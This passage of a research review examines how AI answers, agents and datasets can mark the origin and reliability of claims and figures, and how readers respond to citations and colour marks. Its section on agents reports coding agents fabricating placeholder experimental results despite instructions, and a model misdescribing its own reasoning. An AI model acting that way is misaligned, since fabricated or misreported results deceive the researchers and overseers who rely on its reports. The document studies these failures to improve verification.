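These scores are impressive, but the training examples are easier than the cases in which a reader would need a probe. A plain text search could have labeled every example by checking whether the name appeared in the passage. A probe would be most useful when the page contains the fact and the model also learned it in training, as with Berlin and the page about Germany. Nobody knows the right label in those cases, so the probe's accuracy is hard to test.

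A probe also needs access to activations, so only the developer could run one on a closed model. Once trained, though, it takes the least computation of these methods, and it could detect when a system doesn't use the documents it retrieved. Brink and colleagues found that errors rose by up to 70 percent when a model drew on the wrong one of the two sources, though using the right one didn't guarantee a correct answer.

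### Asking the model

Users can ask a chatbot where it learned something, but GPT-4.1's results in the table above show how poorly this can work. The two zeros are partly unfair, because Huang and colleagues had a language model write titles for web pages that lacked good ones, and GPT-4.1 could hardly have guessed those. Its 23 percent on Wikipedia may overstate how well it can identify its sources, because a Wikipedia title is usually just the name of the article's subject. A model that answers a question about George Harrison can cite "George Harrison" without any memory of the article.

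Models can also misdescribe how they reached an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the activations of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It presumably learned this explanation from training data that described how people add.

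This is one example from an older model, and it concerns a method rather than a source, but statements about sources are likely to have the same problem. A model asked where it learned about the factory has no record to look up, so it can only generate a plausible origin, such as a local newspaper. DebugLM shows that models can learn to report a broad origin accurately if their training includes correct labels. Without such labels, a self-reported source is best treated as a suggestion about where to search.

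### When a probability would be enough

Because the origin of a recalled claim is so hard to establish, a developer might instead mark how likely the claim is to be true. These probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the claims marked "80 percent" are true.

Suppose an answer contains 100 recalled claims. The system gives 60 of them a 95 percent probability of being correct and the other 40 a probability of 60 percent, and both figures are calibrated. We should expect 3 errors in the first group and 16 in the second. A reader who checks only the 40 doubtful claims would find 16 of the 19 errors. If all 100 claims were marked only as "recalled", the reader would not know which to check first.

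Good calibration isn't sufficient. A system that marked every claim "81 percent" would also be perfectly calibrated here, since 81 of the 100 are true, but its marks would be as uninformative as the label "recalled". The probabilities also have to be higher, on average, for true claims than for false ones. A developer can measure calibration only on questions with known answers, so a system that is well calibrated on general knowledge may still be overconfident about a small county.

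The probability that a claim is right doesn't show where it came from, and in the experiments above, accuracy and correct sourcing sometimes differed widely. On the scientific papers, GPT-4.1's answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy (with GPT-4.1 itself as the judge), yet none of its citations were correct. On questions that combined two sources, one of DebugLM's models named both sources for 99.6 percent of the questions but answered only 30 percent correctly. The source test was lenient, since it allowed ten attempts and didn't penalise extra labels, but the gap is still very large.

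For many everyday questions, the probability is the more useful of the two. Someone settling a bet or deciding whether to look up a claim mainly needs to know how likely it is to be true. But a planner who wants to mention the factory in a grant application needs a page to cite, and a 95 percent probability doesn't provide one. It also doesn't show how old the information is or whether it came from the factory's own publicity.

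The origin of claims also matters when a reader combines them. Suppose a report relies on five recalled claims about Alder County, each with a 90 percent chance of being true. If the claims came from unrelated sources and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 59 percent. If they all came from one article that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance is 90 percent. The reader can't tell which case applies without knowing where the claims came from.

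## Marking figures that come from databases, calculations and AI agents

Figures that a system fetches or calculates should be easier to mark than claims it recalls. A system that gets Alder County's median income from a database can save its query and the reply, and one that adjusts the income for inflation can save the program it ran. In principle, either system can mark its figures as it produces them, as an agency does.

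### How a status code gets lost

Suppose the publisher of the Alder County survey estimated the 2025 median from partial returns and marked it E. A user asks a chatbot for the median, and the chatbot gets it through a connector, a program that passes a model's queries to a database. The E can disappear at several points:

1. The database may store the value and its status in separate fields, and the query may ask only for the value.
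2. The connector may drop the status to keep its reply short.
3. The model may receive the letter without the list that explains it, and an E in the SDMX list doesn't mean the same as an E from Statistics Canada.
4. The model may leave the E out of its sentence because the user asked only for the median.

In each case the reader sees "$79,500" and has no reason to suspect that some returns were missing.

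Glama, a directory of connectors, lists one for US Census Bureau data. According to the listing, a search for American Community Survey variables returns the codes for an estimate and its margin of error together. A request can also include separate annotation and flag columns, so a model that requests only the estimate and its margin presumably gets no flag.

The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that reference periods, revision footnotes and notes on methods can be lost in this way. The OECD argues this without measuring it, but cites a related test in which Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted research articles 30 times each. ChatGPT never mentioned a retraction. Like a status code, a retraction notice often sits apart from the text it qualifies.

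Models also appear to drop qualifications that are in the text they summarize. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts. Models often turned a finding about the people in one study into a claim about people in general. The odds of such a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human-written ones. Models may be even more likely to omit a one-letter code than a phrase such as "in this sample", though the study didn't test codes.

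*AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proposes that US agencies' data interfaces return descriptions, units and update times with each query. It also suggests tags that describe data quality. If an interface's reply included the words "estimated from partial returns", the model could mark the figure as an estimate. It could still leave those words out of its answer, so the chatbot's developer would have to require them or have software add them.

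### The right source and the wrong figure

Marking a figure as coming from a database is of little use if the figure is wrong. In *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots quote official statistics. They asked ChatGPT for a table of G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the fund's *World Economic Outlook*. ChatGPT was right 34 percent of the time when they repeated the request in one conversation and 17 percent when they used separate conversations (quoted in Conversable Economist, *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics*, 2026).

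Accuracy was only 14 percent when the researchers supplied the publication itself. The percentages are presumably shares of individual growth rates, since they made only 5 or 10 requests in each set-up. With so few requests, the differences between the set-ups mean little, but all three results are poor.

The fund's solution, also called StatGPT, uses the model only to turn the user's question into a structured query, and the official database supplies the number. Google tried a related method in 2024 with DataGemma, a pair of models connected to Data Commons, its collection of public statistics. One model writes a query beside each statistic it generates, so that software can look up the published value. In September 2025, Google opened the collection to other companies' AI agents through a common standard for connectors (Shah, 2025, *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP)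 Server*).

A US government pilot suggests that such connectors help a great deal. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Gemini for figures from two federal databases. The chatbots got 2.1 percent right for the local health database and none for the government spending database. When the researchers pasted in a simulated database reply, the chatbots picked out the right value nearly every time. Because the difficulty was finding the figure, the researchers built a connector for each database.

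For example, a user might ask what share of adults in Worcester County, Massachusetts, went to the dentist in 2018. The model picks out the year, the measure and the type of area, and the connector turns them into a valid query. Accuracy rose from 18 to 95 percent with the connectors, but accuracy here measures only whether the system retrieved the right number. The health database contains modelled estimates, so a complete answer would also say that the Worcester County figure is a modelled estimate.

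Tebrake and colleagues say their approach delivers the exact published figure "every time". But the figure is exact only for the query the model writes, which may not match the question. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) measured this kind of error with 30 questions about Eurostat data. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a program to answer each question, and Necula ran the test three times. In some conditions, the model received a card explaining the dataset's codes and units.

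| What the model had | Exactly right | Wrong, among programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the dataset's name | 28% | 65% |
| The card as well | 51% | 33% |
| The card and up to three attempts, with error messages | 77% | 23% |
| The card and up to three attempts, without error messages | 77% | 21% |

The most common error without the card was choosing the wrong filters, which happened in 39 of 90 runs, compared with four with the card. Extra attempts also helped, but telling the model what had gone wrong did not increase the number of exact answers. Even in the best conditions, about one in five programs that ran gave a wrong answer with no error message.

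Each of those answers came from Eurostat's database, so a mark such as "reported by Eurostat" would have been true but misleading. A better mark would state the query in words, for example "Eurostat: unemployment rate, women, 2025". A reader who had asked about all workers could then see the mistake.

Necula's scoring also shows how a test can leave out status codes. A correct answer needed the right dataset, filters, values, unit and form. The program's output had a notes field that could have held a flag, but the score didn't depend on that field. A provisional figure could therefore count as exactly right even if the output left out the word "provisional".

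### Pointers instead of numbers

Even after a correct query, a model can miscopy the result or add a number of its own. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) uses a simple safeguard, testing whether every figure in an answer also occurs in the text the system retrieved. This would catch many invented numbers, but it would reject the 6 percent rise in Alder County's real income, which is calculated and appears on neither page. It would also accept the county's 2019 median in a sentence about 2021, because the number appears on the survey page.

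Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, avoid the problem by having the model write a pointer to a data field where the number would go. Software then inserts the value. They call the method SymGen. For Alder County, the model might receive three fields, income_2019 (60,000), income_2025 (79,500) and price_ratio (1.25), and write:

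"The median was {{ income_2025 }}, or {{ 100 * (income_2025 / (income_2019 * price_ratio) - 1) }} percent more than in 2019 after inflation."

The software replaces the first pointer with 79,500. For the second, it works out the formula and inserts the result, 6. A reader who hovers over the 6 can see which fields produced it. Because the software inserts both numbers, the model can't mistype them.

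Pointers would also let the software keep status codes. If the data had a field for the status of income_2025, the software could print "estimated" beside the value whenever the model pointed to it. It could also apply the rule that a result takes the weakest mark among its inputs, because the formula lists those inputs. SymGen doesn't do this, but the addition would be small.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues checked the pointers in 20 summaries of basketball games, where many players have the same number of points or rebounds. More than 99 percent of the pointers referred to the right field. When a program instead searched the finished text for values and matched them to fields, it was right only 35 to 46 percent of the time. A number alone often isn't enough to identify its source, so it is much better to record the source while writing.

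The method sometimes lowered the quality of the text. Basketball summaries written with pointers generally scored slightly lower than ordinary ones on similarity to human-written summaries, though biographies did about as well or better when the model had examples to follow. Letting software do the arithmetic helped on school math problems with very large numbers, where GPT-4 got 75 percent right with pointers and 64 percent when it reasoned in plain text. On the original problems, it got 95 percent either way. These are 2023 models, and current ones would probably handle the pointer syntax better.

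In a user study, 60 people checked basketball summaries against the statistics, some with the links and some without. The researchers had put an error in some of the summaries by replacing one pointer with another that pointed to a similar value. People with the links decided 20 percent faster and felt 5 percent more confident, but they were no better at finding errors. That is a little surprising, because the link on a wrong number should have led to the wrong field. Perhaps people saw that the number matched the linked field and didn't check whether the sentence described that field.

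A pointer also does not ensure that the words around it are true. If the median had risen, "The median fell to {{ income_2025 }}" would be false even though the number was correctly sourced.

### Testing whether the cited lines are enough

Much of the information that people want isn't in structured fields. Journalists in California are building a database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases, which fill over 1.5 million pages. When a model extracts an officer's name from a 35-page file, somebody has to find the relevant lines to check the name.

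The model can cite lines itself, but they may not be enough to support the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a test. Let L(T, Q) be model L's answer to question Q when it reads the full text T. A selection of sentences P from that text is "verifiable provenance" if

L(P, Q) = L(T, Q)

where the equals sign allows for differences in wording. In other words, the same model must give the same answer when it reads only the cited sentences.

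Lin and colleagues asked three models to cite the sentences behind their answers on five sets of 500 questions. On average, the citations failed the test 26 percent of the time for GPT-4o, 35 percent for GPT-4o mini and 47 percent for Gemini 2 Flash. Lin and colleagues describe this as "roughly half", which fits only Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are old, and newer ones may cite better.

Their own system, BLIP, searches for a selection that passes:

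1. It divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by how closely they relate to the question and answer.
2. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on, until the model repeats its original answer. If this takes too long, it switches to a faster search.
3. It deletes sentences from the selection for as long as the answer stays the same.

The result is a short passage in which removing any single sentence would change the answer. These passages averaged 3 to 11 percent of the document, depending on the set of questions, and finding one usually cost a little more than asking the original question. In a small study, eight participants rated the passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search. They also said the passages had the right amount of information 82 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the search.

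A passage that passes the test is enough for the model to produce its answer, but it may not be good evidence for that answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5. The answer is 3, which is also the average of the single number 3, so the method could present that one number as the source. In another example, a model gives the right publication year for a paper, but the passage the method picks out is a reference to a different paper from the same year. A wrong answer can also pass if the model makes the same mistake when it reads the shorter text.

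If the model had learned the answer in training, as in the Berlin example, it might still give that answer after BLIP had deleted every sentence. An empty passage would at least suggest that the model had recalled the claim.

The last step has a more serious drawback for official statistics, because the shortest passage that reproduces a number tends to leave out whatever qualifies it. Suppose the Alder County page has a line with the 2025 median and a footnote saying the figure is an estimate from partial returns. Deleting the footnote doesn't change the answer to "What was the median in 2025?", so BLIP would delete it. A system that uses this method for statistics should add back any notes attached to the lines it keeps.

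### When agents fill gaps without a flag

An AI agent that runs an experiment produces its own data, so it should be able to record the origin of every result. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave the coding agent Claude Code ten machine-learning research tasks. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiment described.

Judging from the logs, a likely reason is that when a program crashed or lacked a component, the agent often made up plausible results and carried on, even when explicitly instructed not to fabricate results. Human reviewers caught some cases because the numbers looked odd, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing that should have been near 0.5. An AI judge that could read the code and logs caught more.

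Inventing an accuracy score resembles imputing a value without an allocation flag, except that the invented score has no donor record and often fills in the one value the experiment was supposed to measure. With a flag, readers would have known that the experiment had failed, though the score still wouldn't have been useful.

Disclosure affects whether such data are legitimate. *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) reports a discussion in which journal editors distinguished synthetic data from fabricated observations. Researchers may use synthetic data to protect patients' privacy, for example, if they report where the data came from and show that the data suit the purpose.

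Later evidence on how often agents invent data is more mixed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes such cases as rare among the failures it found, but it includes one in which an agent was combining the results of trials that measured weight gain. A tool reported that one paper's figures were in images it couldn't read, and refused to estimate them. The agent then assumed that untreated animals had gained about 2,800 grams and calculated the missing averages from that.

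It reported a large negative effect with a p-value of 0.047. The agent had called this step a "reconstruction", which was a rough mark, but the p-value was calculated as if the reconstructed averages were measurements. The calculation therefore left out the uncertainty about the missing values, as happens when an agency imputes a wage only once.

A more common problem in recent work is a real number in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* examines a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity check. OpenAI's best agent wrote 11 of those, and six agents wrote none. An OpenAI model judged the papers. A Claude model regraded 30 of them and ranked the companies' agents in the same order, but it passed twice as many papers, so the pass rate depends a good deal on which model is judging.

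People then traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the numbers without proper support were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. A test of whether a number appears anywhere in the files accepted 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers.

The study's checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, and a results file contained 0.87487 under almost the same name. The checker then repeated the search with ten slightly different numbers, between 0.8739 and 0.8759. None of them fitted the sentence as well, so it certified the claim. Another paper gave a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the closest match was a setting that the agent had chosen before the experiment, so the checker didn't certify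 the claim.

Agents could make this investigation unnecessary by writing pointers to their result files, as SymGen does with data fields. A pointer might still lead to the wrong run, but a reviewer could see which run it pointed to.

Outright substitution needs a different remedy because the data is wrong before anyone writes about it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes earth science agents that generated random numbers when downloads failed and stored them under names that suggested real model output. A checker now stops any program that does this. The developers also banned synthetic substitutes, so a tool that can't reach its source must report a low-confidence failure and name what is missing.

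A failure message, like the dash for October 2025 in the US consumer price index, can't end up in an average by accident. But the rule doesn't cover figures that the model adds from memory. One answer in the same project put an inland city "approximately 392 kilometres" from the coast, a distance that wasn't in the supplied data. The number was roughly right, but readers couldn't distinguish it from the figures that came from data.

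### Datasets that a model has partly labelled

Researchers also use models to fill whole columns of a dataset, for example by labelling thousands of news articles as positive or negative about the economy. If they treat the model's labels as human ones, the results can be badly wrong. The OECD cites a study in which Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on AI-generated survey answers and real ones. 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly, and about a third of those had the opposite sign.

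Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human labels to correct for the model's errors. Suppose a model labels N articles, and people label n others from the same collection. The model labels those n as well. To estimate the share of positive articles, the method calculates

corrected share = model's share on the N articles + (human share − model's share on the n articles)

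Suppose the model labels 40 percent of 10,000 articles positive. On 500 hand-labelled articles, the model labels 42 percent positive and people label 36 percent positive. The model's figure is 6 points too high on the articles we can check, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 40 + (36 − 42) = 34 percent. This is lower than the 36 percent that people labelled positive because the 500 articles seem slightly more positive than the rest. The model labelled 42 percent of them positive, compared with 40 percent of the large group.

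The correction also gives an honest margin of error. The variance of the estimate is approximately

V(model's labels) / N + V(human label − model's label) / n

where V is the variance from one article to the next, with positive counted as 1 and negative as 0. Suppose that on the 500 articles the model wrongly labelled 40 as positive and missed 10 positive ones. The second variance is then 50/500 − 0.06², or about 0.096, and the methods compare as follows:

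| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels only | 40% | ±1.0 points |
| Human labels only | 36% | ±4.2 points |
| Corrected estimate | 34% | ±2.9 points |
| All 10,500 labels in one column, unmarked | 39.8% | ±0.9 points |

Adding the model's labels makes the estimate more precise here because they usually agree with the human labels. If the model had wrongly labelled 100 articles positive and missed 70 that were positive, the corrected estimate would still be 34 percent, but its margin would be ±5.2 points. The researcher would then do better to use the 500 human labels alone.

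The last row of the table shows what happens when human and model labels share one column without a mark. The analyst gets an estimate close to the model's, with a margin so narrow that it excludes the corrected estimate. To apply the correction, the analyst needs to know which 500 labels came from people and how the model labeled the same articles. If the human labels have replaced the model's but are flagged, the analyst could run the same model on those articles again.

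This is easier than survey imputation in one respect, because a researcher can choose articles at random and have people read them, while an agency usually can't find out what people who refused to answer would have said. The correction depends on that random choice. If people labelled only the articles that were difficult for the model, its error rate on those 500 would be higher than its error rate on the other 10,000.

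The mark "human" also has to be accurate. If annotators paste the articles into a chatbot and copy its labels, the model's errors may appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The same can happen to a lesser extent when people edit labels a model suggested, as the annotators did in Zhu and colleagues' study of source sentences. These labels need their own mark, because the correction for the model's errors will be too small if people accept its mistakes.

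## Whether readers of AI answers heed the marks

Suppose the chatbot that answered the question about Alder County accurately marked the battery factory as "recalled". The mark would help a planner only if the planner then looked up the factory before mentioning it in a grant application. Researchers have tested several kinds of marks on readers of AI answers. Some measured how much readers trusted an answer and others measured what readers did with it, and the two measures often give different results.

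### Showing the support for each claim

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that marks individual claims in a chatbot's answers about a set of research papers. The system splits each answer into claims and matches them to claims it has already extracted from the papers. When the user clicks a claim in the answer, the matching claim from a paper appears with its evidence. A side panel lists the relevant claims from the papers, in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it leaves them out. Ordinary citations can't show these omissions. In the health audit by Agnoli and colleagues, omissions accounted for most of the accuracy points that Google's overviews lost.

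These marks depend on the system extracting claims correctly. On 50 biomedical abstracts in which people had labelled the claims, it found 88 percent of them, and 63 percent of the claims it extracted matched a labelled one, for an F1 of 0.73. The 63 percent is probably too low, because the system often split one labelled sentence into several valid claims. On 50 paragraphs with reference claims written by a language model, F1 was 0.65. The tests didn't cover the step that matches the answer's claims to those in the papers, and an error there would put the wrong mark on a correctly extracted claim.

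Twenty-six NASA researchers then edited two AI-written drafts. One summarised four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Each researcher edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with a baseline interface that linked sentences in the chatbot's answers to passages in the papers.

| | Baseline | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
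| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its draft. Martin-Boyle and colleagues calculated reliance, after removing common words such as "the", as

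reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

This formula counts every edit, whether or not it corrects an error. Suppose a draft has 200 counted words, one of which is a wrong number. An editor who corrects only that number scores 0.995, or almost complete reliance, while one who misses it but replaces 50 other words to improve the style scores 0.75. Nobody assessed whether the edits made the drafts more accurate, so PaperTrail may have helped people correct errors without changing this measure.

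The marks also appeared on the chatbot's answers, not on the drafts. To correct a draft, a participant had to ask the chatbot about a statement, inspect the marked answer and then edit the draft. Each new answer took about 90 seconds to arrive, and the suggested time for each task was about 20 minutes. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Marks on the drafts might have had more effect.

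With only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in editing. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished. Some of the 12 entered gibberish or said that slow responses kept them from engaging with the information. Others spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the interface. Excluding them makes sense for testing whether the marks work for people who look at them, but it can also remove people who ignore the marks, so the remaining 26 were probably more attentive than the whole group.

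### Citations that few people open

Most AI search tools mark their answers with links. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured the effect on trust by showing 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI search on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, completeness, trustworthiness and bias, which gave a trust score from 1 to 7.

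Answers with references scored 0.09 points higher on trust than the same answers without them. When the researchers replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, trust fell by a statistically insignificant 0.02 points. They conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid. That is true of these answers, but the increase was small, and any other links in the answer remained valid. Readers apparently missed one bad link or didn't mind it, but they might react differently if every reference were invented.

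In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 for answers with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The system wrote each answer first, then cited the top results of a web search for it. For some participants, it replaced these "valid" citations with random web addresses from other people's questions.

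Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. They estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making them random lowered it by 0.27. That leaves a net gain from random citations of about 0.13, not much more than the standard error of either estimate (0.09). They also treat each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the standard errors too small.

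The loss of 0.27 points is puzzling. Every citation looked like a number in brackets until the reader moved the mouse over it to see the address, and readers did this for only 10 percent of the answers with citations. To lower the overall average by 0.27, they would have had to take nearly 3 points off the answers whose random citations they checked. But those answers averaged 7.55, less than a point below the average for all cited answers. Each participant saw only one kind of citation, so the groups may have differed by chance.

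In everyday use, people open sources even less often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data that 900 US adults agreed to share. According to the results quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, people who visited pages with an AI summary clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result in 8 percent. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary search result in 15 percent of visits.

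The summaries may not explain the whole gap between 8 and 15 percent. When Li and Aral ran more than 11,000 real queries through Google in late 2024, 49 percent of questions produced a summary, but only 4 percent of searches for a particular website did. People looking for a particular website almost always click a result, with or without a summary.

The next table compares how often people checked sources in different settings. It includes two studies from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025).

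| Setting | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Pew Research Center) | Clicking a link in the AI summary | 1% of visits |
| Online study, participants' own questions (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers |
| Online study, set questions (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a source | 26% of answers |
| Participants thinking aloud as they worked (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking a source | 64% |

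People seem to check sources more often when they are in a study, and more still when they have to explain what they are doing. The higher rates therefore probably overstate how often people check on their own.

Leaving a source unopened can be reasonable. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

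p × L > c

Suppose a wrong answer would cost the reader $5, and a check always reveals the error but takes a minute of time worth 50 cents. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 10 percent. In Oumi's test, about 9 percent of Google's overviews were wrong, so a reader with no other information would be right not to check. Ordinary citations don't separate answers with a 2 percent chance of error from those with a 30 percent chance. A mark that did would make it worth checking the doubtful ones.

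### Rejecting wrong answers without rejecting right ones

If a mark makes people distrust everything, it protects them from errors but also leads them to reject good information. Measuring this requires answers known to be right or wrong. In an online experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a prepared reply from an invented AI system. Half the replies were wrong. The replies came with an explanation, three links, both, or neither.

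The last two columns of the table combine these results to show how often readers would end up with the right answer. These figures hold only if readers would behave the same way with a more accurate system, which they may not.

| What the reply included | Agreed with right replies | Agreed with wrong replies | Readers correct if AI is right 50% of the time | Readers correct if AI is right 90% of the time |
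|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation improved both kinds of decision, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowering it with wrong ones by 10. (People agreed with the wrong replies so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

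The best combination of sources and explanations depends on how accurate the AI is. Sources alone are best if it is right half the time, but adding an explanation is better if it is right more than about 57 percent of the time. With an accurate system, readers lose more by doubting right answers than they gain by rejecting wrong ones. The same will be true of marks that warn about errors, so a warning that makes readers slightly more suspicious of everything will do more harm as systems improve.

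When the reply was wrong, people answered correctly 37 percent of the time if they had clicked a link to a source, compared with 24 percent if they hadn't. Nearly two thirds of the answers given after a click were still wrong, although the sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. People chose whether to click, so the 13-point difference may partly reflect greater care or interest in the question.

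Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves, a clue that readers could notice without a link. One reply claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with self-contradictory replies 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for other wrong replies with explanations. Only three questions produced such replies, so something else about those questions might explain the difference. Still, Kim and colleagues reasonably suggest that software could highlight contradictions, which would mark a clue that many readers miss.

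### Colouring the doubtful figures

Colour can show readers which part of an answer to check. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars using an AI search tool. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. The tool ran on GPT-3, which reports a probability for each token it generates. One group saw measurements in green if this probability was above 50 percent and in red otherwise. Another group saw only the red marks, and a third saw no colours.

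All three groups were about equally accurate on two routine choices. On the third, the tool tended to give a car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. Without colours, 26 percent of people chose correctly, compared with 58 percent with both colours and 53 percent with red alone. The marks therefore helped people reject errors without making them noticeably worse at using correct information.

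The colours did this mostly by prompting a second search. Among people whose first search asked for the whole comparison, only 2 of 19 in the group without colours asked a meaningful follow-up question, regardless of whether the tool's answer was right or wrong. In the two groups with colours, 5 of 24 did so on a routine choice and 15 of 31 on the misleading one.

The experiment made checking unusually worthwhile. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the tool the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the misleading choice, so anyone who searched again was likely to get the right figure. With a real system, a second search might repeat the error, and more of the red marks might be false alarms. GPT-3 is also long out of date. But the main finding is that people will check a figure if a colour singles it out and checking is easy, which is about readers and probably doesn't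 depend much on the model.

The colours barely affected how reliable people thought the tool was, though their decisions improved a great deal. They rated its reliability at 4.1 out of 5 without colours, 4.0 with both and 3.8 with red alone, differences that could be due to chance. In the PaperTrail study, reported trust fell but editing didn't measurably change. A survey of trust is therefore a poor test of whether a mark works.

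Li and Aral also tested colours, using the explanation Google gave for its scheme in Bard. They put green on statements with valid references and orange on statements that conflicted with other material online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If about half the highlighted answers had both colours, these figures suggest that those answers scored about the same as unmarked ones and that nearly all the loss came from answers with orange alone. Li and Aral instead conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the confidence it shows is high or low.

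This group also spent about five seconds less on each page than people who saw plain answers. But the researchers had removed the links from the highlighted answers, so the shorter time may not mean that the colours discouraged checking. Readers had nothing on the page to check an orange statement with, whereas the car buyers could search again. The lower trust may also have been justified, since the orange statements were in dispute. Each rating covered a whole answer, so we can't tell whether people doubted only the orange statements or the rest of the answer too.

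Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise a less encouraging 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson. Marks on uncertain words made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, but often slowed them down and didn't reliably improve their judgment of when to rely on the AI. Their judgment could fail to improve if the marks also led them to reject right answers.

### What readers make of unmarked claims

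Marking one statement can also change how people judge others. In a 2020 study, Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines. People who saw these warnings rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. It disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clear that an unmarked headline might not have been checked.

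Readers who reason this way are sometimes right. Suppose an AI answer contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and a checker examines them all, flagging 7 of the wrong ones and no correct ones. Only 3 of the 93 unmarked claims are then wrong, so they deserve more trust than an average claim did before the check. But if the checker examined only 30 claims and flagged the 3 errors among them, the 97 unmarked claims would include 7 errors. A reader who assumed the checker had examined everything might expect almost none.

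The two colour experiments come closest to testing the effect on AI answers, because both compared marking only the doubtful text with marking both kinds. Li and Aral found lower trust when only doubtful text was marked, whereas the effect would have raised trust if it dominated people's view of an answer. The car buyers' accuracy differed by only 5 points between the two schemes, with about 40 people in each group. But neither experiment measured belief in the unmarked statements separately. A proper test would include an error the system failed to mark and measure whether people accept it more often when other errors carry warnings.

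When the marks are citations, a missing mark can make readers doubt a claim. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 people wrote that they had rejected the AI's answer when it came without sources, and one described missing links as "a red flag". So people may trust an unmarked claim if they are used to warnings, and doubt it if they are used to citations. Bard marked some statements in green or orange and left others plain, so its users could have either trusted or doubted the plain ones.

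### AI readers and users of official statistics

In both fields, people responded to marks they saw while making a decision. Planners chose different areas when a map showed the uncertainty, and the car buyers searched again when a measurement was shown in red. But recognising a problem wasn't enough to change what people did. Planners left margins of error out of grant applications because funders wanted a single number, and the NASA researchers kept most of the AI's draft although they trusted the model less.

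Agencies mostly mark their weaker figures, while AI search tools put citations on claims of every quality. In the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, showing a numerical range with an official figure slightly lowered people's trust in the figure. Citations slightly raise trust in AI answers, even though the cited page often doesn't support the claim.

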